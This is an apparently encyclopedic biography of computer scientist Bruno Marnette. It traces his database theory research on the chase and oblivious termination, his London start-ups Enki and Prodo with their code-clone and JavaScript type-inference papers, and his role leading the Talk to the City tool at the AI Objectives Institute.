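# Bruno Marnette: from database theory to the AI Objectives Institute

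## Education, first research and the sources for the career

Bruno Marnette is a computer scientist whose career has moved from database theory to software for public consultation. He studied computer science and then cognitive science in and around Paris until 2007. He wrote a doctorate on database theory at Oxford, dated 2010, and worked that same year at INRIA Saclay, a centre of France's national institute for computer science. Between about 2015 and 2019 he co-founded and worked in the London software companies Enki and Prodo. In 2023 or later the AI Objectives Institute (AOI), a nonprofit research lab, named a Bruno Marnette as team lead of Talk to the City, an open-source tool that summarises what large groups of people think. It uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read, summarise and write language.

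The academic years are the best documented, because Marnette published steadily and the papers give dates and affiliations. There is less evidence after 2012, and the main evidence that the database theorist and the AOI team lead are the same person is their shared name.

### Education

Marnette briefly described his education in *Bruno Marnette*, an undated profile on the website of Oxford's computer science department. He took his first degree at the École normale supérieure (ENS) de Cachan, one of a small group of selective French state colleges, and completed the MPRI, a research master's in computer science, there in 2006. He completed a second master's, the CogMaster in cognitive science, in 2007 while studying at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales, a Paris graduate school for the social sciences. When he wrote the profile, he was finishing his Oxford doctorate and about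 to start a post-doc, a fixed-term research job.

The profile probably dates from about 2010, the year of all three publications it lists. The thesis is also from 2010, according to *Bruno Marnette*, his author page in dblp, a large online bibliography of computer science. *Tractable schema mappings under oblivious termination* (Marnette, 2010) deals with rules for moving data from one database layout to another. No source gives the year he began the doctorate. The publications concern logic, databases and program code, and show no visible influence of his cognitive science degree.

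### The first papers: reasoning about the sizes of sets

Marnette was still a master's student when his first paper, *On Algorithms and Complexity for Sets with Cardinality Constraints*, came out in August 2005. It addresses a problem from the automatic checking of programs. He wrote it with Viktor Kuncak and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the title page lists him at ENS Cachan.

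Many programs store a collection of items together with a counter of those items. Such a program is correct only if the counter always matches the collection, and a tool for proving this without running the program has to reason about both sets and numbers. Kuncak and Rinard (2004) had already shown, in *The First-Order Theory of Sets with Cardinality Constraints is Decidable*, that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any statement in a rich language about sets and their sizes is true, but the procedure required too much computation.

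Suppose that in an office 10 people speak French, 7 speak German and 12 speak at least one of the two. Everyone in the office belongs to one of four groups: both languages, French only, German only or neither. The three totals give three equations for the sizes of these groups, which imply that 5 people speak both languages, 5 speak only French and 2 speak only German. If the third total were 18, the totals would contradict each other, because 8 people would have to speak only German and minus one would have to speak both.

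A third language splits each of the four regions in two, making eight. In general, each person is either in or out of each set, so *n* sets produce 2ⁿ regions. Thirty sets produce 1,073,741,824 regions, and a method that writes down one unknown per region becomes impractical long before that. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square, which is 900 for an input of size thirty.

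The first result of the 2005 report avoids writing all the regions down, without making the problem tractable. The report restricts the language to statements without "for every set" or "there exists a set", which covers many of the conditions that arise in checking programs. The algorithm begins by guessing a specific number for every unknown size. To bound the guesses, Marnette and colleagues used a theorem of Christos Papadimitriou about systems of *m* equations in *n* unknowns, where no coefficient or constant exceeds *a* in absolute value. If such a system has any solution in non-negative whole numbers, it has one in which no unknown exceeds *n*(*ma*)^(2*m*+1). This bound is enormous because *n* can grow exponentially with the number of sets, but its number of digits is polynomial in the length of the original formula, so a computer can write the guesses down.

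The second phase divides the totals. It takes one set, say the French speakers, and splits every required total into a share inside the set and a share outside it. It then splits each share again by the next set, and so on until each branch has reached a single region. There the check is easy. A total that does not count the region must have nothing left, and the totals that do count it must all have the same number left. For the office the successful split looks like this:

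| Region | Share of the 10 French speakers | Share of the 7 German speakers | Share of the 12 who speak either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| French only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| German only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm works through the regions one at a time and keeps only the current branch in memory, so it needs only polynomial space. It may still have to try a great many splits. According to Marnette and colleagues, the worst-case running time fell from doubly to singly exponential.

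Less than two years later, in *Polynomial Constraints for Sets with Cardinality Bounds*, Marnette, Kuncak and Rinard (2007) credited Kuncak's MIT thesis with a better bound, based on an algorithm that guesses a short solution and verifies it in polynomial time. The 2005 report had come close to this idea. In a footnote, the researchers said they knew of no satisfiable case without a "sparse" solution, one in which nearly all the regions are empty, and a sparse solution is short enough to guess. The full problem is still NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

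The 2007 paper therefore develops the other half of the report, a restricted language that is tractable. Its statements describe a tree-shaped hierarchy of sets, called an *itree*. An itree can record that some subsets together make up their parent set, that they do not overlap, and that a set's size lies within a given range. It can also divide the same set in several independent ways.

The paper's example is a media library of at most 90 items. By content, the library consists of at least 5 videos and at least 25 pieces of music. By size, it consists of at most 50 small files and at most 15 big files, with no overlap between them. A further division separates MP3 and AVI files. The algorithm first passes bounds up the tree. The size limits allow at most 65 items in all, which is tighter than the stated limit of 90, and the music alone requires at least 25. The algorithm then passes bounds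 back down. Since the library has at least 25 items and at most 15 of them are big, at least 10 must be small. If the description had required 70 pieces of music, the upward pass would have found a minimum of 70 and a maximum of 65 and reported a contradiction.

Marnette and colleagues proved that the upward pass, after some tidying of the tree, is enough to decide whether a description is consistent, and that it takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Their main theorem concerns entailment, which is whether one description implies another. This matters because a program checker must confirm that the facts established at one point in a program guarantee what the next procedure requires. Entailment between itrees can be tested in polynomial time. Marnette and colleagues knew of no earlier polynomial-time language that could express unions, disjointness and size ranges together.

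Requiring the hierarchy to be a tree rules out some fairly ordinary sets. In the media library, nobody can add a set of jazz MP3s that lies inside both "music" and "MP3", because neither of those sets contains the other and a tree allows each set only one parent. The 2007 paper also showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if the hierarchy may be any network without loops. The 2005 report, which used a slightly different definition with three conditions, had gone further and shown that dropping any one of them makes the problem NP-hard. The proof takes a problem known to be hard, whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, and restates it as a question about sets. These results concern worst cases, and the 2007 paper contains no timings on real programs.

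Marnette studied the same kind of question in his doctorate, as the word "tractable" in the thesis title suggests. He looked for restrictions on a set of rules that would keep the computation feasible while leaving the rules general enough to be useful.

### INRIA Saclay

According to his Oxford profile, Marnette planned to join Serge Abiteboul at INRIA Saclay, in a project called Webdam. In *The ERC Webdam on Foundations of Web Data Management*, Abiteboul, Senellart and Vianu (2012) described it as a five-year project funded by the European Research Council that began in December 2008. It aimed to develop a formal theory of data spread across many independent systems on the web, and part of the work used rule languages close to those of Marnette's doctorate. He already knew the group, as Webdam (2009) had announced a visit from him on 16 April of that year, when he was still a doctoral student.

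Marnette did go to INRIA Saclay. In the disclaimer that opens *Resolution and Datalog Rewriting Under Value Invention and Equality Constraints* (2012), he states that he wrote this preliminary report there in 2010. This was very likely the planned post-doc, although he does not mention Webdam, Abiteboul or a job title in the disclaimer, and no source gives the post's start or end date. Abiteboul and colleagues cite none of Marnette's papers in their overview, but they cite only a few key works.

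The report concerns questions that a database can answer only with the help of rules. For example, a rule might require every employee to have a manager, while the database lists Ada as an employee but contains no manager for her. One way to find out whether Ada has a manager is to extend the data with a row in which some unknown person manages her. Database theorists call this procedure the *chase*. Another way is to leave the data alone and rewrite the question as "Is there a manager on file for Ada, or is Ada an employee?" Marnette gave a general method for working backwards from the question this way, and proved that it finds a "yes" exactly when the chase does, for any set of rules of the two standard kinds. Neither method is certain to stop, because no algorithm can settle the problem for arbitrary rules.

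Researchers had therefore identified several tractable families of rules, and three of the main ones had little in common except that their definitions or algorithms relied on the chase. Marnette showed that for all three, one can translate the rules and the question together into plain Datalog, an older rule language that cannot invent unknown people like Ada's manager. He concluded that the newer languages add no expressive power to Datalog for answering questions, but that users can write rules in the more flexible notation and still benefit from existing techniques for running Datalog fast. He described the proofs as sketches and released the text more than two years after writing it, warning that the references might be out of date.

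### How far the sources describe one person

There is little doubt that the sources for the years up to 2010 concern the same person. The University of Oxford included the 2007 paper on set sizes in its list of Marnette's publications, and the paper's title page gives his address as ENS Cachan, where he took his first degree according to his Oxford profile. The INRIA report also fits, since one of its three families of rules is defined by "oblivious termination", the subject of his thesis.

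The link between Oxford and the London companies relies more on dblp. A single dblp author page lists the Oxford papers and two later ones from the Prodo period, a 2018 paper on finding copied code and a 2019 paper on inferring types in JavaScript programs. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than a curriculum vitae, because bibliographies sometimes merge people with the same name and the page shows no affiliations that would rule out a mix-up.

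The last step, to AOI, has the least support. On its product page for *Talk to the City*, AOI named Bruno Marnette as team lead but did not describe his background. No known AOI biography or personal profile connects the team lead with the Oxford doctorate or with Prodo, though a longer search might find one. AOI's GitHub account, AIObjectives, includes a project described as "Bruno's Moral Learning Hackathon", last updated in April 2024, but a first name alone is almost no evidence that this is the same person. The identification is unconfirmed but plausible, because the full name matches and a computer scientist with experience of running software companies would suit the job.

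The sources leave two gaps in Marnette's career, from roughly 2012 to 2015 and from 2019 to about 2023. As of February 2026, dblp listed no publications between 2012 and 2018 and none after 2019. The 2012 entry is the INRIA report, which Marnette had written two years earlier, so the last paper published soon after the work was a 2011 description of a data exchange tool. The London companies account for the time from about 2015. AOI's product page is undated, but it describes a consultation held in Taiwan in 2023, so it dates from that year or later.

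## Database research at Oxford: moving data between schemas

Marnette's doctoral research was on *data exchange*, which means converting data from one schema to another. A *schema* is the set of tables and columns in which a database stores its data. The new schema may require facts that the old data does not contain, so copying the data is not enough. Marnette's main contribution, from 2009, was a condition on the rules for moving the data. If the rules meet this condition, a computer can put placeholders where facts are missing and is certain to finish in polynomial time.

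### A missing manager

Suppose a company has a table, Staff, that lists each person's department. Its two rows are for Ada and Ben, who both work in Sales. The company's new database has two different tables. Managers pairs each department with its manager, and ReportsTo pairs each person with their manager. Nobody has recorded who manages Sales.

One rule connects the old table to the new ones:

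Staff(p, d) → there is an m with Managers(d, m) and ReportsTo(p, m)

In words, if person p works in department d, then somebody manages d and p reports to that manager. Database theorists call this a *tuple-generating dependency*, a rule that if certain rows exist, certain others must exist too. The new database also has a *functional dependency*, a rule that one value determines another. Here the department determines the manager, so no department can have two managers. A *schema mapping* is the set of all the rules that relate the two schemas.

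The chase adds and merges data until every rule holds. For Ada's row, it creates an unknown manager, N1, and adds Managers(Sales, N1) and ReportsTo(Ada, N1). For Ben's row, it creates N2 and adds two similar rows. The functional dependency allows Sales only one manager, so the chase merges N2 into N1. If another old table named Cleo as the Sales manager, the chase would replace N1 with Cleo. If two old tables named different managers, the chase would fail, because no database could satisfy the rules. For such cases, *Exchange-Repairs* (ten Cate, Halpert and Kolaitis, 2018) proposed changing the old data as little as possible so that a solution exists.

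The chase leaves the manager's name unknown. Its result is what ten Cate and colleagues call a *universal solution*, which becomes part of any other valid version of the new database once suitable values replace the unknowns. This makes it a safe basis for answering questions. Ada and Ben share a manager in the universal solution, so they share one in every valid version. The manager's name can differ between versions, so the question of who manages them has no certain answer.

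### Why the chase may never stop

In the company example, the chase finishes after a few steps. It never finishes with the rule "every person has a parent who is a person". Starting from Ada, it adds a parent N1, who is also a person and so needs a parent N2, and so on. No algorithm can determine, for every set of rules and every database, whether the chase will stop.

The answer also depends on how the chase decides when to apply a rule. Take the rule R(x, y) → there is a z with R(x, z), and a database containing only the row R(a, b). Grahne and Onet (2013), in *Anatomy of the chase*, used this rule to separate several versions of the procedure:

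| Version of the chase | When it applies the rule | What happens from R(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only if no suitable z exists yet | It stops at once, because b is already a suitable z |
| Oblivious | Once for every pair of x and y | It adds R(a, N1), which forms a new pair, then R(a, N2), and so on forever |
| Semi-oblivious | Once for every x | It adds R(a, f(a)) and stops |

The semi-oblivious chase names each invented value according to where it came from. The name f(a) means "the value invented for a". When the row R(a, f(a)) matches the rule again, x is still a, so the rule produces the same name and adds nothing new.

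The oblivious chase is of little practical use by itself. In the lecture slides *Database Theory*, Krötzsch (2025) notes that it tends not to terminate even in simple cases and recommends the standard version. The choice between the standard and semi-oblivious versions is less clear. With the rule R(x, y) → there is a z with R(y, z) and the single row R(a, a), the standard chase stops at once, while the semi-oblivious chase creates f(a), then f(f(a)), and never finishes. But each semi-oblivious step takes less computation, because the computer does not have to check whether a suitable value already exists. The order of the steps also has no effect on whether the semi-oblivious chase stops, whereas with some rules the standard chase stops under one order and runs forever under another.

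### From termination to tractability

In his solo paper *Generalized Schema-Mappings*, Marnette (2009) proposed accepting a schema mapping if the semi-oblivious chase stops on every possible source database. He called this condition *oblivious termination*, and his thesis takes its title from the term. The name is slightly confusing today because the condition concerns the semi-oblivious chase, which uses names like f(a), and not the fully oblivious chase in the table.

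A procedure that always stops could still take impractically long. The central result, which Marnette restated in his 2012 report, rules this out by limiting how deeply the names can nest. Ada has depth one, f(Ada) depth two and f(f(Ada)) depth three. If a set of rules ensures oblivious termination, the names have a maximum depth that depends only on the rules, however large the database is.

A short argument shows why, at least for tuple-generating dependencies. It uses a test database with one row in each source table, where every value is a star. Replacing every value in a real database with a star gives part of this test database. Each chase step on the real data therefore corresponds to a step on the test data, where f(Ada) becomes f(★) and names are nested equally deeply. Because the chase stops on the test database, the nesting there has a maximum depth, and no real database can produce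 deeper nesting.

A fixed depth limits the number of names. Suppose the database has 100 values and the rules use one kind of name, with two arguments, such as f(Ada, Sales). There are at most 100 + 100² = 10,100 names of depth two or less, and 100 + 10,100² = 102,010,100 of depth three or less. The second number is large, but it grows only as the fourth power of the number of values. The number of possible rows and the running time are therefore also polynomial. This makes the problem tractable for a fixed set of rules, though the exponent can be high if the rules are complicated.

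The condition is hard to check. If the chase stops on the same test database, the rules are safe, but a chase that has run for a year might still stop later. Grahne and Onet cite Marnette's proof that a program can eventually confirm every mapping that meets the condition, but no program can also reject every mapping that fails it.

Marnette therefore also proposed *super-weak acyclicity*, a stricter test that always gives an answer. It extends *weak acyclicity*, a test that Ronald Fagin and colleagues published in 2005. A set of rules fails weak acyclicity if a value in some column can lead, perhaps through several rules and columns, to a new value being invented in the same column. The parent rule fails because each person leads to a new person in the Person table.

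Weak acyclicity looks only at columns, which makes it too strict for a rule such as R(x, x) → there is a y with R(x, y). The rule fails the test because a value in the second column leads to a new value in the second column. But from R(a, a) the chase adds only R(a, f(a)) and then stops, because the rule cannot apply to a row whose two entries differ. Super-weak acyclicity tracks the exact places where values occur inside each rule. It accepts this rule because the pattern R(x, f(x)) cannot match R(x, x). According to Grahne and Onet, super-weak acyclicity accepts every set of rules that weak acyclicity accepts, as well as others, and can still be tested in polynomial time.

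Super-weak acyclicity still rejects some harmless rules. Grahne and Onet gave the example S(x) and R(x, y) → there is a z with R(y, z). The chase always stops with this rule, because the rule applies only when x is on the list S, and no invented value is ever added to S. The condition does not take this into account.

Oxford researchers later found a more general test. In *Acyclicity Notions for Existential Rules and Their Application to Query Answering* (2014), Cuenca Grau, Horrocks and colleagues described super-weak acyclicity as one of the most general conditions known in database theory, and proved that their own *model-summarising acyclicity* accepts strictly more sets of rules. Checking it can take exponential time in the worst case. They also took the question of termination beyond moving data between company databases by applying their tests to 336 ontologies, which are formal descriptions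 of the concepts in a field. Many passed, and the chase usually did not produce an excessive number of facts.

DBScholar, a citation index covering four database venues, lists 18 papers that cite *Generalized Schema-Mappings* (2009), the latest from 2025. Two of the 18 are by Marnette and colleagues, and twelve refer to the chase in their titles.

### Checking what the rules imply

The chase can also show whether a set of rules implies a further rule. In the company example, the only fact that mattered about Ada and Ben was that they were in the same department, so the chase proved that any two people in one department report to a common manager. The method is to start with the smallest set of rows that fits the "if" part of the new rule, run the chase, and see whether the "then" part appears. It gives a definite answer only if the chase stops.

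Marnette and Geerts (2010), in *Static analysis of schema-mappings ensuring oblivious termination*, developed this for a richer kind of mapping. Ordinary rules specify what the new database must contain but allow it to contain more. The richer mappings can also include rules from the new database back to the old one, such as "everyone in ReportsTo must appear in Staff", and rules with alternatives, such as "the manager is either in this department or in head office". Marnette and Geerts adapted the termination condition to alternatives, and to cases where the old data is a trusted master copy that must not change. Under these conditions they obtained algorithms for deciding what a mapping implies, with bounds on the computation required.

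### Functional dependencies at scale

The argument about nested names does not directly cover functional dependencies, because merging two values disturbs names that the chase has already assigned. In 2009 Marnette solved this by leaving the values unchanged and recording equalities in a separate table. The one-manager rule then adds a row to that table stating that N1 equals N2. Where another rule needs the same value in two places, its rewritten version accepts two values that the table lists as equal. More familiar encodings copy each row for every equal value, and the copies can cause the chase to create more new values.

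Cuenca Grau and colleagues adopted this technique, which they call *singularisation*, but pointed out that a rule can often be rewritten in several ways, some of which may pass a termination test while others fail. They refined the method to give upper and lower bounds on what it can achieve.

Several practical tools had become fast by generating scripts in SQL, the standard database language, but the scripts could not enforce functional dependencies in the new database. Marnette, Mecca and Papotti (2010) began *Scalable Data Exchange with Functional Dependencies* by showing that, for some mappings, no SQL script can compute a solution. For example, if each department can have only one manager, but one department lists N1 and N2, another N2 and N3, and a third N3 and N4, then all four must be the same person. Such a chain of merges can be any length, but a script of ordinary queries without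 loops or recursion can follow only a fixed number of links.

They then identified many practical cases in which SQL is sufficient, and wrote a "best-effort" algorithm for them. They reported that it produced better solutions than earlier algorithms and scaled well to large databases. Marnette later used an example from this work that has the same structure as the company mapping. The idea is to avoid creating duplicates that need merging. New rules first list the departments that need a manager, then choose one manager per department, reusing any already on file, and only then connect the staff:

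Staff(p, d) and Chosen(d, m) → Managers(d, m) and ReportsTo(p, m)

The unknown manager now depends only on the department, so Ada and Ben get the same one from the start. This rewriting is a heuristic and does not work for every mapping.

In 2011 Marnette and four colleagues, including Mecca and Papotti, published a short description of ++Spicy, an open-source tool for schema mapping and data exchange. The tool used functional dependencies, which Bonifati, Ileana and Linardi (2016) still called a bottleneck in *Functional Dependencies Unleashed for Scalable Data Exchange*. Tools that relied entirely on SQL usually needed additional information to support them, and other tools became much slower when they included them. Several of Marnette's co-authors went on to do related work. *An Overview of the LLUNATIC System*, by Geerts, Mecca and colleagues, describes a system for both moving data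 and cleaning errors out of it.

### Datalog with invented values

Marnette also worked on languages for querying data with unknown values. From 2008 he wrote several papers with François Bry, Tim Furche and others on RDF, a format for data on the web. The papers covered RDFLog, described in the title as "like Datalog for RDF", and SPARQLog, an extension of the RDF query language SPARQL. He also wrote a 2009 paper with Georg Gottlob and Gianluigi Greco on a separate subject, the complexity of constraint satisfaction.

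The best-known line of this work is Datalog+/-, a family of rule languages. The plus stands for features that plain Datalog lacks, such as invented values, and the minus for restrictions that keep the computation manageable. Marnette wrote a 2010 paper on Datalog+/- with Andrea Calì, Georg Gottlob, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Andreas Pieris, and it included oblivious termination as one of these restrictions.

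Such rules are also tractable if they are *guarded*, even when the chase never terminates. In a guarded rule, one row in the "if" part contains all the values that matter. The parent rule is guarded because its "if" part has only one row. Its chase runs forever, but a computer needs only the first two invented generations to establish that Ada has a grandparent. The depth needed depends on both the question and the rules, whereas under oblivious termination it depends only on the rules.

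This shared limit on depth, which does not depend on the data, explains much of Marnette's later result that Datalog can replace these newer languages for answering questions. In his 2012 report, Marnette moved the invented names out of the rows and into the names of the tables. To represent Parent(Ada, f(Ada)), the program stores only Ada, in a special table for pairs whose second entry is f of the first. Because depth is limited, there are finitely many such patterns, so a finite set of ordinary Datalog rules can handle them all. But the number of patterns, and therefore of rules, can be very large. Marnette called his algorithms "very much non-optimal" and left open how to compute a Datalog program of reasonable size.

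## Software companies and machine learning on code

Marnette's first documented work after the database research was at two London start-ups that made tools for programmers. Enki taught programming in short daily exercises. Prodo Tech applied machine learning to code and later built a framework for web applications. During the Prodo years, Marnette co-wrote two papers, one on finding copied code and one on inferring what type of data each part of a program handles.

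### Enki

Enki launched in December 2015 as a phone app for professional programmers. Its entry on BetaList, a site that introduces start-ups, describes a five-minute daily "workout" of short lessons and challenges. Each tip fit on one phone screen, so that people who already knew the basics could learn on a commute or while their code compiled.

Enki's launch post, *Why we're building Enki*, based the case for the app on conversations with more than a thousand developers. Over 85% thought it important to learn something every day, and well over half said lack of time held them back. Enki did not explain how it chose these developers and had a product to promote, so the figures are weak evidence about programmers in general.

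Sources differ on who founded Enki. Zonebourse's *Historique de carrière de Bruno Marnette*, a career record on a French stock market site, names Kirill Makharinsky, Marnette, Aaron Talsky and Liz Howard as founders. It lists Marnette as founder and technical head from January 2015 to July 2016. Enki credits only Makharinsky on its current website.

The launch post is better evidence than either, because it comes from the company's early days. Its author announced the app "with my cofounder Bruno Marnette". The post is undated, but according to a note at the top, Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, had featured Enki that day. Product Hunt's *Enki* gives the first launch as 10 December 2015. The company therefore called Marnette a co-founder at the time, though his job title and dates come from Zonebourse alone.

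Enki continued after Marnette left. It now sells AI-supported coaching in coding, data and other skills, and says on its App Store page that it has over 3 million users.

### Prodo Tech

Prodo Tech was incorporated on 2 August 2016, according to its entry in the official British company register, Companies House's *PRODO TECH LTD*. That was a month after Marnette left Enki, if Zonebourse's date is right. Menna's *PRODO TECH LTD*, a commercial copy of the register's data, lists "Dr" Bruno Marnette as a director from the first day. The "Dr" fits the database researcher's Oxford doctorate, which slightly strengthens the link between him and the London companies.

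Zonebourse names Marnette, Sergio Giro, Samir Talwar and Tom Dawes as the founders and Marnette as chief executive, without dates. The register data fits this account. It lists Talwar from the first day as a person with significant control, which usually means holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes, and Dawes as a director from that November. Giro is not listed, but the 2019 research paper thanks him as a member of the Prodo team.

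Zonebourse says the business uses machine learning, data science and human guidance to read and correct code. The two papers deal with problems of this kind.

### Finding copied code by comparing pictures

Programmers often copy a piece of code and adapt it for another purpose. Researchers call these copies *code clones*. If the original contains a bug, the clones probably contain it too, and someone has to find them all to fix it. Exact copies are easy to find, but clones are harder to find when a programmer has renamed variables or added or removed lines.

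Most people can see at a glance that two blocks of code have the same shape. *A picture is worth a thousand words* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Marnette, 2018) presents Vincent, a detector of similar code based on this idea. Vincent colours the different elements of the language as a programmer's editor would, converts the coloured text into an image, and compares it with images of other code.

The researchers tried two ways of measuring how alike two images are. *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of items two collections share by the number that appear in either. If two collections share 60 items and each has 20 others, the similarity is 60/100, or 0.6. *Earth mover's distance* is the least work needed to rearrange one pattern into another, as if the patterns were piles of soil. Jaccard similarity gave better results.

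Blurring the images before comparing them also raised detection performance by 1 to 6 percent. If a programmer renames "total" to "count", the letters change, but a patch of the same colour stays in the same place. Blurring makes the comparison depend less on the letters and more on the patch.

The main test used Java code with extensive modifications and compared Vincent with five established detectors: CCFinderX, Deckard, iClones, NiCad and Simian. It measured each tool's *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of reported pairs that are real clones) and *recall* (the share of real clone pairs that the tool reports). Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues found Vincent's score comparable to the others.

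Comparing pictures was therefore not clearly better on average, but Vincent made different mistakes. The researchers ran Vincent and NiCad on three software systems and sorted the results into pairs that both tools found and pairs that only one found. According to the website for *A picture is worth a thousand words*, Ragkhitwetsagul then checked 100 randomly chosen pairs from each system by hand. Vincent missed some true clones but found others that NiCad missed, so a programmer might benefit from running both. The check relied on one person's judgement, and it is often debatable whether two heavily edited pieces of code still count as copies.

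### Inferring types in JavaScript

Marnette wrote the 2019 paper with three colleagues at Prodo Tech, Jessica Schrouff, Kai Wohlfahrt and Liam Atkinson. They presented it at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

Every value in a program has a *type*, such as number, string (a piece of text) or boolean (true or false). Many languages require programmers to declare types in advance, which lets a computer catch some mistakes before the program runs. JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, does not. Take this line:

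`let total = price + 5;`

If `price` is the number 10, `total` is 15. If `price` is the string "10", perhaps because a customer typed it into a form, JavaScript joins the two values as text and `total` becomes "105". The program keeps running without an error message. A tool that inferred the type of `price` could warn the programmer.

Schrouff, Wohlfahrt and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring JavaScript Types Using Graph Neural Networks*, trained a network to make such inferences. They first turned each program into a graph, a set of points (*nodes*) joined by links. The grammar of JavaScript already gives every program a tree structure, and the example line has six nodes:

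| Part of the line | Kind of node | Property | Text | Linked in the tree to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole line | VariableDeclaration | let | | The definition |
| The definition | VariableDeclarator | | | The whole line, `total`, the sum |
| `total` | Identifier | | total | The definition |
| The sum | BinaryExpression | + | | The definition, `price`, `5` |
| `price` | Identifier | | price | The sum |
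| `5` | NumericLiteral | | 5 | The sum |

The researchers then added links that the tree lacks. A "defined-by" link, for example, connects `price` to the place where the program defines it, possibly many lines earlier. They distinguished 96 kinds of link but merged them into two groups for this first version, one for links in the tree and one for all the others.

A *graph neural network* first turns the information at each node into a list of numbers. Then, in each of several rounds, it computes a new list for every node from the lists of that node's neighbours. In the tree above, `price` is one link from the sum, two from the definition and three from `total`, so after three rounds information about `price` can influence the prediction for `total`. If an earlier line defined `price` as "10", that evidence can travel along the defined-by link.

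After the last round, the network gives each node a probability for each of eight types: object, string, function, number, undefined, array, boolean and null. These are statistical guesses, unlike the conclusions that followed with certainty from the logical rules in Marnette's doctorate.

Schrouff and colleagues compared two designs. The simpler one, a graph convolutional network, learned separate weights for each round. The other, a gated graph neural network, reused the same weights in every round and learned how much of each node's old list to keep. They also gave the gated network a "master node" through which distant parts of a program could exchange information directly, but it did not seem to help, and nine of the ten best configurations did not use one.

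The training data consisted of 10,268 JavaScript files from 660 projects on GitHub, and the test data of 3,539 files from 136 other projects. Copied code could have made the test too easy, so the researchers used Simian, one of the clone detectors from the 2018 comparison, to remove files that overlapped heavily. They obtained the correct answers by running each project's own tests and recording the type of each value as the code executed.

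The gated network scored 90.79% on the test files and the simpler one scored 87.25%. These are F1 scores averaged over all the scored nodes, which equal ordinary accuracy when each node has one correct type and receives one prediction. The gated network scored 98.01% on the training files, about seven points higher than on the test files, which came from unfamiliar projects.

The score covers only 226,878 of the 1,043,333 nodes in the test files, or about 22%. Another 751,824 had no known type, mostly because the projects' tests never reached them or recorded no type for them. The researchers also left out 64,631 nodes whose type was obvious from the grammar, as it presumably is for the `5` in the example. Accuracy on the excluded nodes is unknown, and code that a project's tests never run may differ from code they do run.

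The eight types are also very broad. A correct answer of "object" does not distinguish a customer from an invoice, and confusing the two is a common mistake. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledged that the task's simplicity might explain the high accuracy. They compared their result with the 81% of a 2015 system by Veselin Raychev and colleagues, but that system chose among more types and predicted them only for function inputs, so the ten-point difference does not show which method is better.

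One example in the paper, a function that applies an operation to every item in a list, shows how the network used variable names. With names such as "array" and "result", the network identified the main variables correctly. When the researchers replaced the names with single letters, most predictions stayed correct, but the network predicted with some confidence that the list items were strings, although they could have been of any type. A warning based on that prediction would have been wrong. The researchers planned to add measures of uncertainty and to use the inferred types to detect mismatches, but in the paper they did not test whether the network could find actual bugs.

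Other researchers soon went beyond the eight fixed types. *LambdaNet* (Wei, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) also used a graph neural network, but for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with optional type declarations. It could predict types that programmers had defined themselves, including ones absent from its training data.

Schrouff and colleagues described their work as a first step towards automatic code repair, and software can now do far more. In *42 posts tagged “react”*, Willison (2026) recounted a conversation with someone at a medium-sized company whose AI coding agents had just rewritten its iPhone and Android apps.

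### The Prodo framework and the end of the company

Later in 2019 Prodo released a framework, ready-made code on which developers build applications. The entry *Prodo* in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the public code to August 2019. Prodo introduced the framework on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, as several months' work by a team of six.

The framework extended React, a JavaScript library for building the visible parts of a web page. React redraws the page when the data changes, but developers still need a way to manage the data. In *Bringing the simplicity of React to your entire stack*, Dawes (2019) argued that Redux, the usual tool for this, required too much repetitive code. Dawes illustrated the alternative with a chat application in which people can "like" a message. The developer writes one line that adds 1 to the message's count, and the framework finds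 and updates the parts of the page that display it.

Prodo continued its research on types. Dawes wrote that the company was also building developer tools, including one that would use machine learning to add type declarations to code automatically. No source shows whether Prodo released it.

The framework attracted little attention. By July 2025 it had 114 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Redux had about 50,000 in 2019, according to *Why can't developers KISS?* (Onurbon, 2019), a pseudonymous post on Prodo's blog. The post also listed obstacles to simplifying software, including developers' attachment to complicated tools and the risk of competing with Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

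Prodo Tech began winding up on 15 June 2020, less than a year after the framework's release, and Companies House records its dissolution on 1 February 2022. It closed through a members' voluntary liquidation, which British law reserves for companies that can pay their debts in full, and Menna lists a declaration of solvency from July 2020. No source explains why the owners chose to close a solvent company.

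## Leading Talk to the City at the AI Objectives Institute

AOI named Marnette (probably the same person as the Oxford researcher) as team lead for Talk to the City. The tool uses an LLM to extract people's opinions as short *claims* and group the claims into a report. Its trials are much better documented than his role in them.

### AOI and the origin of the tool

Peter Eckersley, a privacy and technology expert, co-founded the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) to steer AI away from single-minded, destructive goals. He died in September 2022, and the entrepreneur Deger Turan took over the institute, according to IAPP's *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023). Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher, credits Eckersley with the idea for Talk to the City. AOI's *Process Card* (2024), a standard description of the tool, dates the start of its design to February 2023,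 so other people developed it after his death.

Some of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Its grant page, *AI Objectives Institute* (2023), lists a recommended $500,000 for Talk to the City and a second project, Moral Mirror. OpenAI also funded a pilot that AOI ran with Chatham House, a London policy institute, and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for online consultation. According to the pilot's report, *Recursive Public*, the team was one of ten to receive an OpenAI grant for democratic input into AI.

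### What Marnette did

AOI's product page, *Talk to the City*, gives Marnette's title but not his duties. The page is undated but probably dates from late 2023 or early 2024. It lists a report on interviews in Michigan as "coming soon", and AOI had published that report by June 2024. A directory of civic technology repeats the page's wording in an entry also titled *Talk to the City*, which dates from 6 December 2023 and last changed on 25 March 2024.

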